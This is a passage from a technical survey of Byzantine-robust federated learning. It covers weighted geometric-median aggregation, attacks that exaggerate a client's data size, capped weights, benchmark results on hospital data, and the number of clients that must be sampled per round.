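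$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1 - \big(\frac{\alpha+p}{1-\alpha}\big)^2}}$$

of $c$, or within $r + \nu$ if that is larger, as long as $p < 1-2\alpha$. The remaining pull has the same effect as some extra corruption. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the bound is $1.06r$ for the exact median and $1.09r$ for a net pull of 0.05. More precision than that gains almost nothing.

In the example with $M = 1{,}000$, the net pull after three iterations is 0.59 when starting from the average and 0.04 when starting from the origin. A corrupted client cannot hide a bad estimate from this measure by moving farther away, because its pull never exceeds its weight.

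### Recommended settings and warning signs

The following settings are a reasonable default for a server that expects up to a quarter of the weight to be corrupted.

- **Input check:** reject any update that contains an infinite or undefined number. Multiplying infinity by a weight of zero gives an undefined result, which would spread to the whole model.
- **Start:** use the previous model, or the coordinatewise median if the server sees individual updates.
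- **Smoothing:** set $\nu$ to about a tenth of the length of a typical honest update, and fix it before the round starts.
- **Iterations:** run at least three if each one requires a round of communication. Otherwise, run until the net pull is below 0.05, with a limit of perhaps 50 iterations.

Three iterations are too few if the corrupted share may reach 40%. When the algorithm starts from the previous model, eight iterations reduce the error in the table above from 30% to about 4% of the honest update's length.

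An operator can find many bad settings in an existing library by running it for three iterations on the four honest updates and the corrupted update $(1{,}000{,}000,\ 0)$, all with equal weights. The corrupted update should come first in the list, in case the library starts from the first update it receives.

| First coordinate of the result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | The solver starts from zero |
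| 0.577 | The solver ignores the limit and runs to convergence |
| 1 | The library returns the medoid |
| About 3,900 | The solver starts from the average |
| 200,000 | $\nu$ is far too large, or the library computes an average |
| 1,000,000 | The solver starts from the first update, with a tiny $\nu$ |

A second test should use nine updates close to $(1,0)$ and one at the origin. If the first coordinate of the result is near 0.0007 after three iterations, the solver is starting from zero with $\nu = 10^{-6}$, and clients that return the model unchanged can stall training.

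During training, the clearest warning sign is a net pull that is still large when the solver stops. The operator can also test the solver by moving the most distant update in a round ten times farther from the estimate, in the same direction, and recomputing the aggregate. A sound solver gives nearly the same aggregate. If the aggregate moves about ten times farther from the other updates, the server is still computing something close to an average.

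## Weighting clients by how much data they hold

FedAvg weights each client by its number of training examples, and RFA uses the same weights in its geometric median. A weighted average gives heavier clients more influence but leaves every client some, whereas a client with half the total weight determines a weighted median by itself.

### Why servers weight by data

Weighting clients by how much data they hold makes sense for an average for two reasons. If client $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and its average loss on them is $F_k$, then the average loss over all $n$ examples is $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k$, so the weighted average of the clients' gradients is exactly the gradient that the server would compute if it held all the data. The weights also reduce noise by giving more influence to updates based on more examples, which are more accurate.

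Neither reason fully applies to the median. The weighted median of the gradients is generally not the gradient of the pooled loss, and the median gives more influence to accurate updates even without weights. According to *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023), an honest client's gradient typically lies about $\sqrt{d/n_k}$ from the true one, where $d$ is the number of parameters. A client's share in a Weiszfeld iteration is proportional to its weight divided by its distance, so here it is proportional to $\alpha_k\sqrt{n_k}$. With equal weights, a client with nine times as much data as another therefore counts about three times as much.

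If many clients have similar data, weights proportional to $\sqrt{n_k}$ would therefore make the median about as accurate as the data-weighted average. Suppose 50 clients have 100 examples each and another 50 have 900 each. Compared with square-root weights, equal weights raise the variance of the median's error by 25%, and weights proportional to $n_k$ raise it by 5%. Reducing noise is therefore a weak reason, on its own, to weight clients in a median by $n_k$.

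### The breakdown point is half the weight

The earlier bounds carry over to shares of the weight, and *Weight for Robustness* (2025) adds one that depends on the average honest client instead of the farthest one. If corrupted clients hold a share $\lambda < 1/2$ of the weight, the distance from the weighted median to the honest clients' weighted average is at most

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-2\lambda}$$

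times the honest clients' own average distance from it, also weighted. The factor is 1.5 for $\lambda = 0.25$ and 5.5 for $\lambda = 0.45$.

Weighting clients by how much data they hold can make the median more or less robust to corrupted clients. With ten clients, a single corrupted client can break the weighted median if it holds 55% of the data. Six corrupted clients would break an unweighted median, but they cannot break the weighted one if each holds 5% of the data.

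### When one client fixes the output

A client can fix the output with less than half the weight. Suppose client $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and sends $w_j$. At that point, the other clients' combined pull is

$$p = \sum_{k \ne j} \alpha_k \frac{w_k - w_j}{\lVert w_k - w_j \rVert}.$$

Moving a short distance $h$ away from $w_j$ adds $\alpha_j h$ to the weighted total distance through client $j$. It reduces the other clients' part by at most about $h\lVert p\rVert$, which happens when the move is in the direction of $p$. So no move lowers the total if

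$$\alpha_j \ge \lVert p \rVert,$$

and in that case $w_j$ is a median. This is the test that Vardi and Zhang's algorithm applies when an estimate lands on an update.

Each of the other clients pulls with a force equal to its weight, so $\lVert p \rVert$ can never exceed $1-\alpha_j$. A client with at least half the total weight therefore always meets the condition, whatever the others send. Even if that client is honest, its update becomes the aggregate and the other clients' updates have no effect.

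For example, suppose three small clients have 100 examples each and send $(0,3)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,-3)$, while a large client sends $(4,0)$. At $(4,0)$, the small clients pull the weighted geometric median left with a combined force of $80 + 100 + 80 = 260$, measured in examples. The output therefore equals the large client's update once that client has 260 examples, or 46% of the total.

| Large client's examples | Its share of the weight | Weighted average | Weighted geometric median |
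|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | $(1.00,\,0)$ | $(0,\,0)$ |
| 200 | 40% | $(1.60,\,0)$ | $(1.73,\,0)$ |
| 250 | 45% | $(1.82,\,0)$ | $(3.40,\,0)$ |
| 260 | 46% | $(1.86,\,0)$ | $(4,\,0)$ |
| 300 | 50% | $(2.00,\,0)$ | $(4,\,0)$ |

The median protects the small clients better than the average does when the large client has 25% of the weight, but worse once it has about 40% or more. If the large client holds 260 examples, it still can't move the median beyond $(4,0)$ along this axis, even by sending $(1{,}000{,}000,\ 0)$. With 299 examples it can move the median about 30 units, and with 300 it can move it any distance.

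In high dimension, the threshold for an ordinary honest client can be lower. If all updates differ by independent noise of the same size, the other clients' combined pull on any one update is only about 71% of their weight. A client then determines the output once it holds about 41% of the total weight, provided many clients share the rest. A client with much more data than the others needs even less weight, because its update is less noisy and lies closer to the middle.

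### Clients that misreport their data

These calculations assume that the server knows how much data each client has, but usually it knows only what the clients report. In *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) describe a "weight attack" in which clients lie about how much data they have, and they point out that privacy rules leave the server no effective way to check. To get half the weight, a client has to claim as many examples as all the others have together. With 100 clients holding 600 images each, it would have to claim 59,400.

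Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested how much damage such a lie does. They divided MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits very unevenly among 100 clients. One attacker claimed ten million examples, which gave it over 99% of the weight. In some runs it sent the negative of the current model, and in others it trained on wrong labels. They also ran the negation attack on a model that predicts text from Shakespeare.

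The server used the average, the coordinatewise median or a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each coordinate. With the reported weights, all three rules failed, and even the two robust ones ended up worse than random guessing. Portnoy and colleagues did not test the geometric median, but by the condition above, an exact weighted geometric median would have returned the attacker's update unchanged.

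### Weighted and unweighted rules on hospital data

Weighting can cause problems even when all clients report their dataset sizes honestly. In a preprint, Malkani compared weighted and unweighted rules on three datasets from FLamby, a benchmark that keeps medical data divided by the institution or region it came from.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Shares of the training data | Two largest together |
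|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-Heart-Disease | Heart disease | 40.9%, 35.4%, 17.5%, 6.2% | 76% |
| Fed-TCGA-BRCA | Survival with breast cancer | 28.6%, 18.9%, 18.0%, 14.9%, 14.9%, 4.6% | 48% |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | Type of skin lesion | 53.4%, 17.0%, 14.5%, 9.7%, 3.5%, 1.9% | 70% |

Malkani did 54,214 training runs with eight aggregation rules. Each hospital took a turn as the attacker, and then each pair of hospitals did. The attackers flipped labels, reversed their updates, sent noise or used subtler manipulations.

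When a large hospital attacks, the model is harmed both by the attack and by the loss of that hospital's honest data. Malkani separated the two effects with a control run that leaves the attacker out while the other hospitals train on the same batches as before. The drop in accuracy from the clean run to the control is due to the missing data, and any further drop in the attacked run is due to the attack. The table gives both drops for the geometric median, in percentage points of each dataset's own accuracy measure.

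| Attacker | Share | Data loss, unweighted | Attack damage, unweighted | Data loss, weighted | Attack damage, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart) | 40.9% | 15.0 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| Hungary (heart) | 35.4% | 15.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Northeast (breast cancer) | 28.6% | 6.2 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| Centre 0 (skin) | 53.4% | 7.7 | 3.3 | 14.6 | 19.5 |

The result is clearest on the skin dataset. With centre 0 as the attacker, three rules that use weights in their robust step lost 16.1 to 25.1 points to the attack itself: the coordinatewise median, the geometric median and centered clipping, which shortens distant updates before averaging. Their unweighted versions and the unweighted trimmed mean lost 2.3 to 3.8 points. Under most attacks, the weighted coordinatewise median did no better than guessing.

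Without the controls, the unweighted rules would have looked much worse than they were. The unweighted geometric median lost 11 points in total when centre 0 attacked, but the attack itself caused only 3.3 of them. The rest came from losing that hospital's honest data, which no aggregation rule can recover.

Centre 0 also had essentially all the influence over both weighted medians when every hospital was honest. Centre 1's accuracy on its own patients was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted FedAvg. The other five hospitals lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the federation, so they had little reason to take part.

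Malkani concludes that sample weights should stay out of the robust step. This is right for the skin data, but the heart data don't support it as a general rule. On the heart data, where no hospital has half the weight, the unweighted geometric median reached 64.1% accuracy averaged over attackers and attacks, while the weighted one stayed close to 70%. Weighting increased attack damage, but the weighted median started from a higher accuracy and lost less when a large hospital's data were missing.

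Weighting also protects against small attackers. When two hospitals other than centre 0 attacked the skin model, the unweighted geometric median lost 6.2 points and the weighted one lost nothing, because centre 0 was honest and determined the result. Averaged over all 15 pairs of attackers, attack damage was about 6 points for both versions. The weighted median concentrates the entire risk in centre 0, which may be acceptable only if that hospital runs the server.

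In the breast cancer data, the two largest regions have just under half the weight. As mentioned earlier, this pair breaks the weighted median if the solver stops after ten iterations, but not if it runs to convergence. By the formula for a solver that starts from the average, about a quarter of the attackers' distance would still remain after ten iterations.

### Which hospitals lose influence

Hospitals given equal weights can still have unequal influence. When every hospital was honest, the unweighted medians, trimmed mean and centered clipping gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates lay far from the rest. In the heart data, this was Switzerland, the smallest, with 30 patients. In the other two datasets, larger institutions tended to send the more distant updates. In the skin model, the geometric median gave centre 0 only 43% of an equal share of influence. The smallest centre's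 accuracy on its own patients was 91.3% with the geometric median, up from 76.6% with unweighted FedAvg.

An operator therefore cannot predict from size alone which clients will lose accuracy. Average accuracy can also hide the loss. When all hospitals were honest, weighting the geometric median raised average accuracy on the heart data from 70.1% to 74.5%, but the worst-served hospital's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 63.4%. In one attack on the same data, the attacker's update stayed within the normal spread of the honest ones. This attack had the smallest effect on average accuracy, but under the unweighted geometric median it lowered the worst-served honest hospital's accuracy by 8.6 points.

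The study tests only linear models, including a linear layer on top of fixed image features for the skin data, in federations of four to six institutions. The breast cancer test sets contain 32 deaths, so the results for single regions are noisy. Malkani assumes that hospitals report truthfully how much data they hold, which favours the weighted rules.

### Equal weights

Weighting clients equally makes falsely reported dataset sizes irrelevant, but it changes the training objective. The server then optimizes average performance across clients instead of across examples. In the Shakespeare data that Pillutla and colleagues used, a role with 90 examples would count as much as one with 70,600.

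Weighting clients equally lowers accuracy more when they hold very different amounts of data. On the skin data with honest hospitals, FedAvg reached 49.6% unweighted and 54.8% weighted. In Portnoy and colleagues' experiments without attackers, ignoring sizes lowered accuracy, most of all for the coordinatewise median. If all clients hold similar amounts of data, equal weights barely affect accuracy and are the obvious choice.

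They also require the server to know that each client is a separate participant. Otherwise an attacker can get a majority by registering many small clients.

### Capped weights

As a compromise, Portnoy and colleagues propose counting no client as having more than $U$ examples. The operator decides what fraction of clients may be corrupted and what share of the total weight they may hold. The server then picks the largest $U$ that keeps the heaviest clients, up to that fraction, within that share. The server doesn't need to identify the corrupted clients, because no group of the same size can weigh more than the heaviest clients.

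For the skin data, suppose that any one centre may be corrupted, so no centre is allowed more than a third of the weight. Centre 0 has 9,930 images and the others have 8,667 together, so the cap is 4,333 images. Centre 0's share falls from 53.4% to 33.3%, and the other centres keep their sizes relative to each other. To protect against two corrupted centres by keeping any two below 40% of the weight, the server has to lower the cap to about 1,000 images, which gives the four largest centres equal weight.

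The cap limits the effect of lying about dataset size but doesn't remove it. If the smallest centre, with 351 images, claims to have ten million, the server computes a new cap of 8,316 from the reported sizes, and that centre's share of the weight rises from 1.9% to a third. The operator chose a third as the limit, so the median's guarantee still holds.

In Portnoy and colleagues' tests without attackers, capped weights did about as well as full weights. When up to 10% of clients attacked and exaggerated how much data they held, the robust rules stayed accurate under the cap. The cap let the heaviest 10% of clients hold up to half the total weight, which is the geometric median's breakdown point. Limiting their share to a third is safer and gives a factor of 1.155 in Minsker's bound.

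Clients can still train on all their data, because the cap only affects how the server counts it. Portnoy and colleagues note that this works better in practice than discarding examples. The cap shifts the objective towards the smaller clients, though less than equal weights would. They also prove that, for very large populations, the server can choose the cap from a random sample of clients, with some safety margin.

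Square-root weights are a milder alternative. They reduce centre 0's share of the total weight to 34%, but the two largest centres together still hold 53%, and a client can still get any share by claiming enough data.

### Learned weights

The server can also ignore reported sizes and learn the weights from the updates. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) describes AutoGM, which chooses the weights $\alpha_k$ and the median $z$ together by minimising

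$$\sum_k \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \alpha \rVert^2,$$

where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Here $\lambda$ is a setting that the operator chooses. A very large $\lambda$ makes the weights nearly equal. With $\lambda = 0$, the server can bring the whole expression to zero by giving one client all the weight and returning its update, so a badly chosen $\lambda$ creates the very problem that the operator wants to avoid. In between, distant clients get less weight or none, which makes the median's bias against unusual hospitals stronger.

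*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* goes further and learns the weights as part of training. Its algorithm, FedLAW, works as follows.

1. The clients send gradients, and the server takes a trial step with the current weights.
2. The server sends out the trial model, and the clients return their losses and gradients for it.
3. The server raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the trial step and lowers those of clients with high losses.
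4. It keeps a fixed number of the largest weights, sets the rest to zero and limits each weight to a maximum.
5. It then repeats the step from the original model with the new weights.

In tests with 200 clients, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when 40% of clients trained on wrong labels. The best alternative reached 62.2%. When 40% of clients sent reversed gradients and the clients' data differed strongly, FedLAW reached 59.4%, while RFA diverged.

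These tests provide little evidence about a federation with one dominant hospital, because the researchers varied which labels clients held and divided each group's data evenly among its clients. FedLAW also needs two exchanges per training step and an assumed number of attackers. Its guarantee requires a limit on the length of corrupted gradients, which the server can enforce by shortening long ones. The server must see every client's gradient, which secure averaging prevents. FedLAW's objective also favors clients with low losses, so a hospital may lose weight just because its patients are hard to diagnose.

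### Checking the shares before training and in every round

An operator who keeps data weights can find most of these problems with simple arithmetic.

1. Before training, compute each client's share of the reported data. Write down the largest share and the sum of the two largest.
2. Decide how many corrupted clients the system must tolerate, and add up that many of the largest shares. The sum should be at most a third, or 40% if the operator accepts a larger error.
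3. If the sum is too large, lower the cap until it passes. If it is too large even with equal weights, there are too few clients. With four hospitals, for example, no choice of weights protects a median against every possible pair of attackers.
4. Repeat the calculation in each round with the clients that actually responded, and lower the cap for that round if necessary.
5. Record every round in which the aggregate is almost identical to one client's update. If the same client appears repeatedly, it is probably controlling the model.

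The fourth step matters because a client's share of the data in a round can be far larger than its share in the population. If the server samples the largest Shakespeare role with nine average-sized ones, that role's share rises from 3% to about 70%. At ten roles per round, it takes part in about 16 of every 1,000 rounds, and in most of them it would determine the output of an exact weighted median.

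Missing clients have the same effect. No hospital in the heart dataset has half the data, but if Cleveland is offline for a round, Hungary has 59.9% of the remaining weight. If Hungary is offline, Cleveland has 63.4%.

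## Training over many rounds: clients per round and local steps

The median's guarantee holds in a round only if corrupted clients have less than half of that round's total weight. Training repeats the aggregation hundreds or thousands of times, usually with a new random sample of clients, and each round starts from the previous round's model. An operator therefore also needs to know how often a sample will violate this condition and whether errors accumulate across rounds.

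### The RFA loop

A round of RFA begins like a round of FedAvg. The server sends the current model $w_t$ to $m$ randomly chosen clients, and each client trains it on its own data. The server then runs the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm on the trained parameters, weighting each client by its number of examples, and uses the result as $w_{t+1}$.

The server doesn't need to know how many clients are corrupted.

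Pillutla and colleagues give two reasons for aggregating parameters and not gradients. Clients can do more work per message, and assumptions about the distribution of parameters are easier to interpret. The first is really a reason for taking local steps. Suppose every client takes $K$ steps of size $\gamma$, and let $\bar g_k$ be the average of the $K$ gradients that client $k$ used. Its final parameters are $w_t - \gamma K \bar g_k$, so

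$$\operatorname{median}(w_k) = w_t - \gamma K \operatorname{median}(\bar g_k).$$

Clients could therefore send their average gradients instead, and the server would get the same new model. The two schemes differ when clients take different numbers of steps. This happened in the RFA experiments, where each client made a fixed number of passes over its data, so clients with more data took more steps.

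### What the convergence theorem assumes

The 2019 theorem covers linear regression with squared-error loss on fixed features. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a pre-trained network, but training doesn't change them. Under the theorem's assumptions, all clients have equal weight and draw their data from the same distribution, and the server computes the exact median. The corrupted fraction $\rho$ of the population must also be below one half, and the loss must be strongly convex.

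Two further assumptions are that each client uses new examples at every local step and that it returns the average of the second half of its local models instead of the last one. This *tail averaging* reduces noise.

Let $w^*$ be the best model, $d$ the number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the data and $\mu$ the strong-convexity constant. The number $\kappa$ is the largest possible squared length of a feature vector divided by $\mu$. It is large when the loss is nearly flat in some directions. After $N$ local steps, an honest client's expected squared distance from $w^*$ is at most

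$$2\kappa\, e^{-N/4\kappa}\,\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 + \frac{8d\sigma^2}{\mu N}.$$

The first term is what remains of the starting error. The second is noise, because the client has seen only $N$ examples.

The proof then moves from one client to a whole round. Let $\theta < 1/2$ be the share of bad updates the median must withstand, and $C = (1-\theta)/\sqrt{1-2\theta}$ be Minsker's constant for that share.

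1. If $N \ge 4\kappa\log(4C^2\kappa/q)$ for some small probability $q$, the first term is at most $q/(2C^2)$ times the starting squared distance.
2. By Markov's inequality, a client's squared distance exceeds $1/q$ times its expected value with probability at most $q$. Most honest clients are therefore within that limit.
3. If the corrupted clients and the honest clients outside the limit make up at most a fraction $\theta$ of the sample, the median is at most $C$ times as far from $w^*$ as the limit allows.

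Together these steps give

$$\lVert w_{t+1}-w^*\rVert^2 \le \frac12\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2 + \frac{B}{N}, \qquad B = \frac{8C^2d\sigma^2}{q\mu}.$$

The RFA theorem assumes that clients use new examples in every round. These examples are independent of the current model, so the proof can treat each round separately. This makes the argument much simpler than the one by Chen, Su and Xu, whose clients reuse the same data in every round.

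### Fixed local work leaves an error floor

If $N$ is the same in every round, each round halves the previous bound on the squared distance and adds $B/N$ of noise. The bound settles at $2B/N$, since half of $2B/N$ plus $B/N$ is again $2B/N$. Running more rounds doesn't lower this limit, but doubling the number of local steps halves it.

If the clients double their local steps each round, so that $N_t = 2^t N$, the noise added per round halves too. After $T$ rounds, the bound is of order $T/2^T$, which goes to zero.

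Pillutla and colleagues consider the doubling feasible because local computation uses few resources compared with communication. But after 20 doublings a client takes about a million times as many steps as at the start, and the theorem requires a new example for each step. The median writer in their handwriting data has 160 training examples. A client that keeps reusing the same 160 examples approaches the best model for those examples, which differs from $w^*$. Doubling therefore removes the floor only if clients keep collecting new data.

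The floor in the bound also doesn't depend on the number of clients, because the proof only bounds the median's error by $C$ times a typical client's error. This is too pessimistic when clients have similar data, because their independent errors largely cancel in the median, as in the analysis of grouping. Sampling more clients should therefore lower the actual floor.

### Why the number of clients grows with the logarithm of the rounds

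A random sample can contain a larger share of corrupted clients than the population does. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, the share among $m$ sampled clients exceeds $\rho$ by more than $s$ with probability at most $e^{-2ms^2}$. The probability that this happens in any of $T$ rounds is at most $T$ times as large. To keep it below $\delta$, the server needs

$$m \ge \frac{\log(T/\delta)}{2s^2}.$$

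More rounds give more chances of a bad sample, but each additional client per round reduces the probability of a bad sample in that round by a constant factor, so $m$ has to grow only with the logarithm of $T$.

The condition in the 2019 theorem also leaves room for honest clients that miss the accuracy limit:

$$\theta = q + \rho(1-q) + (2-q)\sqrt{\frac{\log(3T/\delta)}{2m}} < \frac12.$$

Pillutla and colleagues give an example with 25% corruption, $q = \delta = 0.01$, 3.3 million rounds and $\theta = 0.49$. They say that about 700 clients per round are enough, but their formula gives about 760. With 700 clients, $\theta$ is 0.4996, which still satisfies the condition but raises $C$ from 3.6 to about 17 and multiplies the error floor by about 22. For 1,000 rounds, the formula gives about 460 clients.

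The small $q$ in this example keeps the number of clients down but reduces accuracy, because the floor is proportional to $1/q$. With $q = 0.1$ and the same $\theta$, the floor is a tenth as high, but the server needs about 1,370 clients.

The 2022 journal version needs far fewer clients per round. In it, Pillutla and colleagues bound the expected error over runs in which no sample contains more than a fraction $\theta$ of corrupted clients. They no longer require most honest clients to be accurate in every round, so the simple condition above applies with $s = \theta - \rho$. The operator chooses $\theta$, and the noise term in the bound is proportional to $1/(1-2\theta)^2$. The table is for 25% corruption, 1,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$.

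| Largest corrupted share allowed in a sample, $\theta$ | Clients per round | $1/(1-2\theta)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 0.45 | 144 | 100 |
| 0.40 | 256 | 25 |
| 0.375 | 369 | 16 |

Going from 100 to 144 clients lowers the factor by 96%, while going from 256 to 369 lowers it by only about a third. The last row uses the value of $\theta$ from Pillutla and colleagues' poster about the result, halfway between $\rho$ and one half.

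### The chance of a corrupted majority

Hoeffding's inequality overstates the risk. If the population is much larger than the sample, the number of corrupted clients in a round follows a binomial distribution, so an operator can compute the probabilities directly. The table lists them for a population in which 25% of clients are corrupted.

| Clients per round | At least half corrupted, in a given round | At least half, at least once in 1,000 rounds | At least 40% corrupted, in a given round | At least 40%, at least once in 1,000 rounds |
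|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8% | practically certain | 22% | practically certain |
| 50 | 0.012% | 12% | 1.4% | practically certain |
| 100 | 0.0000066% | 0.0066% | 0.069% | 50% |

With ten clients per round, corrupted clients make up at least half the sample in about 78 of 1,000 rounds, so a median gives little protection however accurately the server computes it. Sampling about 67 clients per round is enough to keep the corrupted share below half in all 1,000 rounds with 99% probability, and about 175 are needed to keep it below 40%.

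If corrupted clients form a majority in even one round, they can place the exact median anywhere. In the theorem's setting, training recovers quickly because the squared error halves each round, so it takes about 40 rounds to undo a $10^{12}$-fold increase. But a neural network whose parameters have become extremely large may never recover, so an operator should save earlier models and return to one if the parameters suddenly jump.

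These figures assume equal weights and random draws from the whole population. Weighting clients by the amount of data they hold makes the corrupted share vary more from round to round. If corrupted phones are online more often than honest ones, the fraction to use is their share of the phones that respond. A federation of ten hospitals that all take part in every round has no sampling risk, because its corrupted share stays the same throughout training.

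### The original experiments

Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA on two datasets whose clients hold different kinds and amounts of data, so the theorem doesn't apply to either.

| | EMNIST | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 1,000 writers | 628 roles |
| Task | Recognise 62 letters and digits | Predict the next character from the previous 20 |
| Models | Linear; convolutional network | Recurrent network (LSTM) |
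| Clients per round | 100 | about 31 |
| Local work | 5 passes, batches of 50 | 1 pass, batches of 10 |

To corrupt a given share of the weight, they picked clients at random until the clients' combined weight just exceeded that share. They repeated every run five times. For RFA, they reused the learning rates they had tuned for FedAvg on clean data, which if anything favours FedAvg.

RFA converged under the attack that reverses the average, while FedAvg diverged in all but one setting. A simpler method, in which each client takes one gradient step before averaging, also diverged. FedAvg converged on the language model with 1% corruption, but this is weak evidence about frequent attacks because the attack occurred in only 5% of rounds there. Any single role appears in a sample of 31 equally often, so the corrupted group may have been one large role.

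With corrupted data, RFA improved accuracy only for the linear model, but at 25% corruption its performance also fluctuated less during training than FedAvg's.

Some of their runs with only 10 or 50 clients per round diverged, as expected from the sampling table at high corruption. The Shakespeare runs had the same risk. If a quarter of the roles were corrupted, they would make up at least half of a sample of 31 in about 0.13% of rounds, which gives a 23% chance of this happening at least once in 200 rounds. The real risk was probably higher, because the roles had very unequal weights.

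### What the journal version added

The 2022 theorem allows an approximate median and clients with different data. For local work that doubles each round, the expected squared distance from $w^*$ after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2}{2^T} + \frac{c}{(1-2\theta)^2}\Big(\frac{d\sigma^2\,T}{\mu N\,2^T} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{m^2} + \Omega^2\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $N$ is the initial number of local steps. The solver's error $\varepsilon$ refers to a sum of $m$ distances, so $\varepsilon/m$ is the error per client. It doesn't build up over the rounds, because each round halves the contribution of earlier errors. An operator can therefore stop the solver early in every round, as long as the error stays small whatever the corrupted clients send. A solver that starts from the average doesn't meet that condition.

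The last term, $\Omega^2$, measures how much the clients' data differ. It is zero when their data are identical, and neither more rounds nor more local work reduces it.

Pillutla and colleagues extend the theorem to unequal weights by multiplying each client's loss by its weight and then treating the clients equally. The result therefore applies to an equally weighted median of rescaled problems, whereas RFA puts the weights into the median itself. The extension is also very loose when weights vary a lot, because it multiplies both $\kappa$ and $\Omega$ by the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. That ratio is 784 for the Shakespeare data, which multiplies the bound's last term by about 615,000.

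The journal version also tests a variant that runs a single Weiszfeld iteration from the zero vector, so each round needs no more communication than in FedAvg. On EMNIST, even this was more robust than FedAvg. If 25% of the clients send vectors that lie far away in the same direction and the honest clients nearly agree, one iteration leaves an error of 33% of the honest vector's length, compared with 3.7% after three iterations. With this variant, clients should therefore send changes to the model rather than the whole model, because an error of a third is tolerable in one round's change but not in the model itself.

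With no corruption, RFA's accuracy on EMNIST was 1.4 percentage points below FedAvg's. A *personalised* version splits each client's model into a shared part, which the server aggregates with the median, and a personal part that never leaves the client. For a linear model, the gap between the median and plain averaging fell to 0.3 points when both used personal parts. Other clients' corrupted updates can't directly change the personal part, but they can still affect predictions through the shared part.

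### Local steps for non-convex losses

Both RFA theorems require a minimum amount of local work. In the journal version, each client must take at least $4\kappa\log\big(128\kappa/(1-2\theta)^2\big)$ steps. For $\kappa = 10$ and $\theta = 0.375$ this is about 400 steps, while a typical client in the EMNIST experiments took 16, although each of those used 50 examples. The proof requires this minimum because a client's own progress must outweigh the constant by which the median can magnify the client's remaining error.

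*Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* (Zuo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement and extended the theory to non-convex losses, including those of neural networks. In its algorithm, RAGA, each client takes any number of local steps and sends the average of its gradients. The server computes the geometric median of these averages, weighted by the clients' amounts of data, and moves the model in the opposite direction using its own step size. With few local steps, progress per round is slow, but the guarantee still holds.

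If all clients use the same constant local step size $\gamma$ and the server's step size is $\gamma K$, RAGA produces the same model as RFA without tail averaging, by the identity at the start of this section. RAGA's theory is therefore relevant to RFA as people run it. Unlike the 2019 theorem, it allows several local steps on a non-convex loss, data weights in the median, and a solver that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest total distance. Zuo and colleagues prove that training converges if corrupted clients hold less than half the data. For non-convex losses, the rate is $1/T^{2/3-\delta}$ for any small $\delta > 0$, so eight times as many rounds reduce the error to about a quarter. For strongly convex losses, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

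For a non-convex loss, the guarantee concerns reaching a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be a good model. RAGA reaches such a point only as the differences between clients' data vanish, so here too some error remains when data differ. Zuo and colleagues also assume that the honest clients' gradients never exceed a fixed length. The gradients of a strongly convex loss exceed any fixed length far enough from its minimum, so the assumption can hold for such a loss only if the model stays within a bounded region. Every client takes part in every round of RAGA, so a server that samples clients has to add the sampling risk from the table.

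### Misjudging the number of corrupted clients

Many robust rules need an estimate $\hat f$ of the number of corrupted clients. The trimmed mean, for example, discards the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest values of each coordinate. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the estimate is wrong.

They measure a rule by a number $\hat\kappa$, unrelated to the $\kappa$ above. Whichever clients are corrupted, the squared distance from the aggregate to the honest average must be at most $\hat\kappa$ times the honest updates' average squared distance from it. If the true number $f$ is larger than $\hat f$, no such bound need hold. In the trimmed mean, one extreme value that survives the trimming can move the result arbitrarily far. Overestimating is safer but also has a cost, because $\hat\kappa$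 must be at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

for $n$ clients, and the best rules come within a constant factor of this. With 5 corrupted clients out of 100, the lower limit is 0.06 for $\hat f = 5$, 0.36 for $\hat f = 25$ and 0.90 for $\hat f = 45$. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove the same trade-off for complete training runs with several local steps.

Random sampling makes the estimate $\hat f$ harder to set, even for an operator who knows exactly what fraction of the clients is corrupted. If 25% are corrupted and the server draws 100 per round, a trimmed mean with $\hat f = 25$ allows for too few corrupted clients in about 45% of rounds. A 99% chance of never underestimating the number in 1,000 rounds requires $\hat f = 45$. The server would then discard 90 of the 100 values in each coordinate and average the remaining ten, which is close to taking a coordinatewise median.

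The geometric median has no such setting, so its operator can't choose $\hat f$ too low, but it can lose accuracy when there is little corruption. With no corrupted clients, Chen, Zhang and Huang list $\hat\kappa = 1$ for it, which is also the limit that their formula approaches when $\hat f$ is just under half of the clients. In the worst case, the median therefore loses as much accuracy as a rule that is always set to tolerate the largest possible minority of corrupted clients. This worst case requires lopsided honest updates, because the median equals the average and loses no accuracy when the updates are symmetric around their average.

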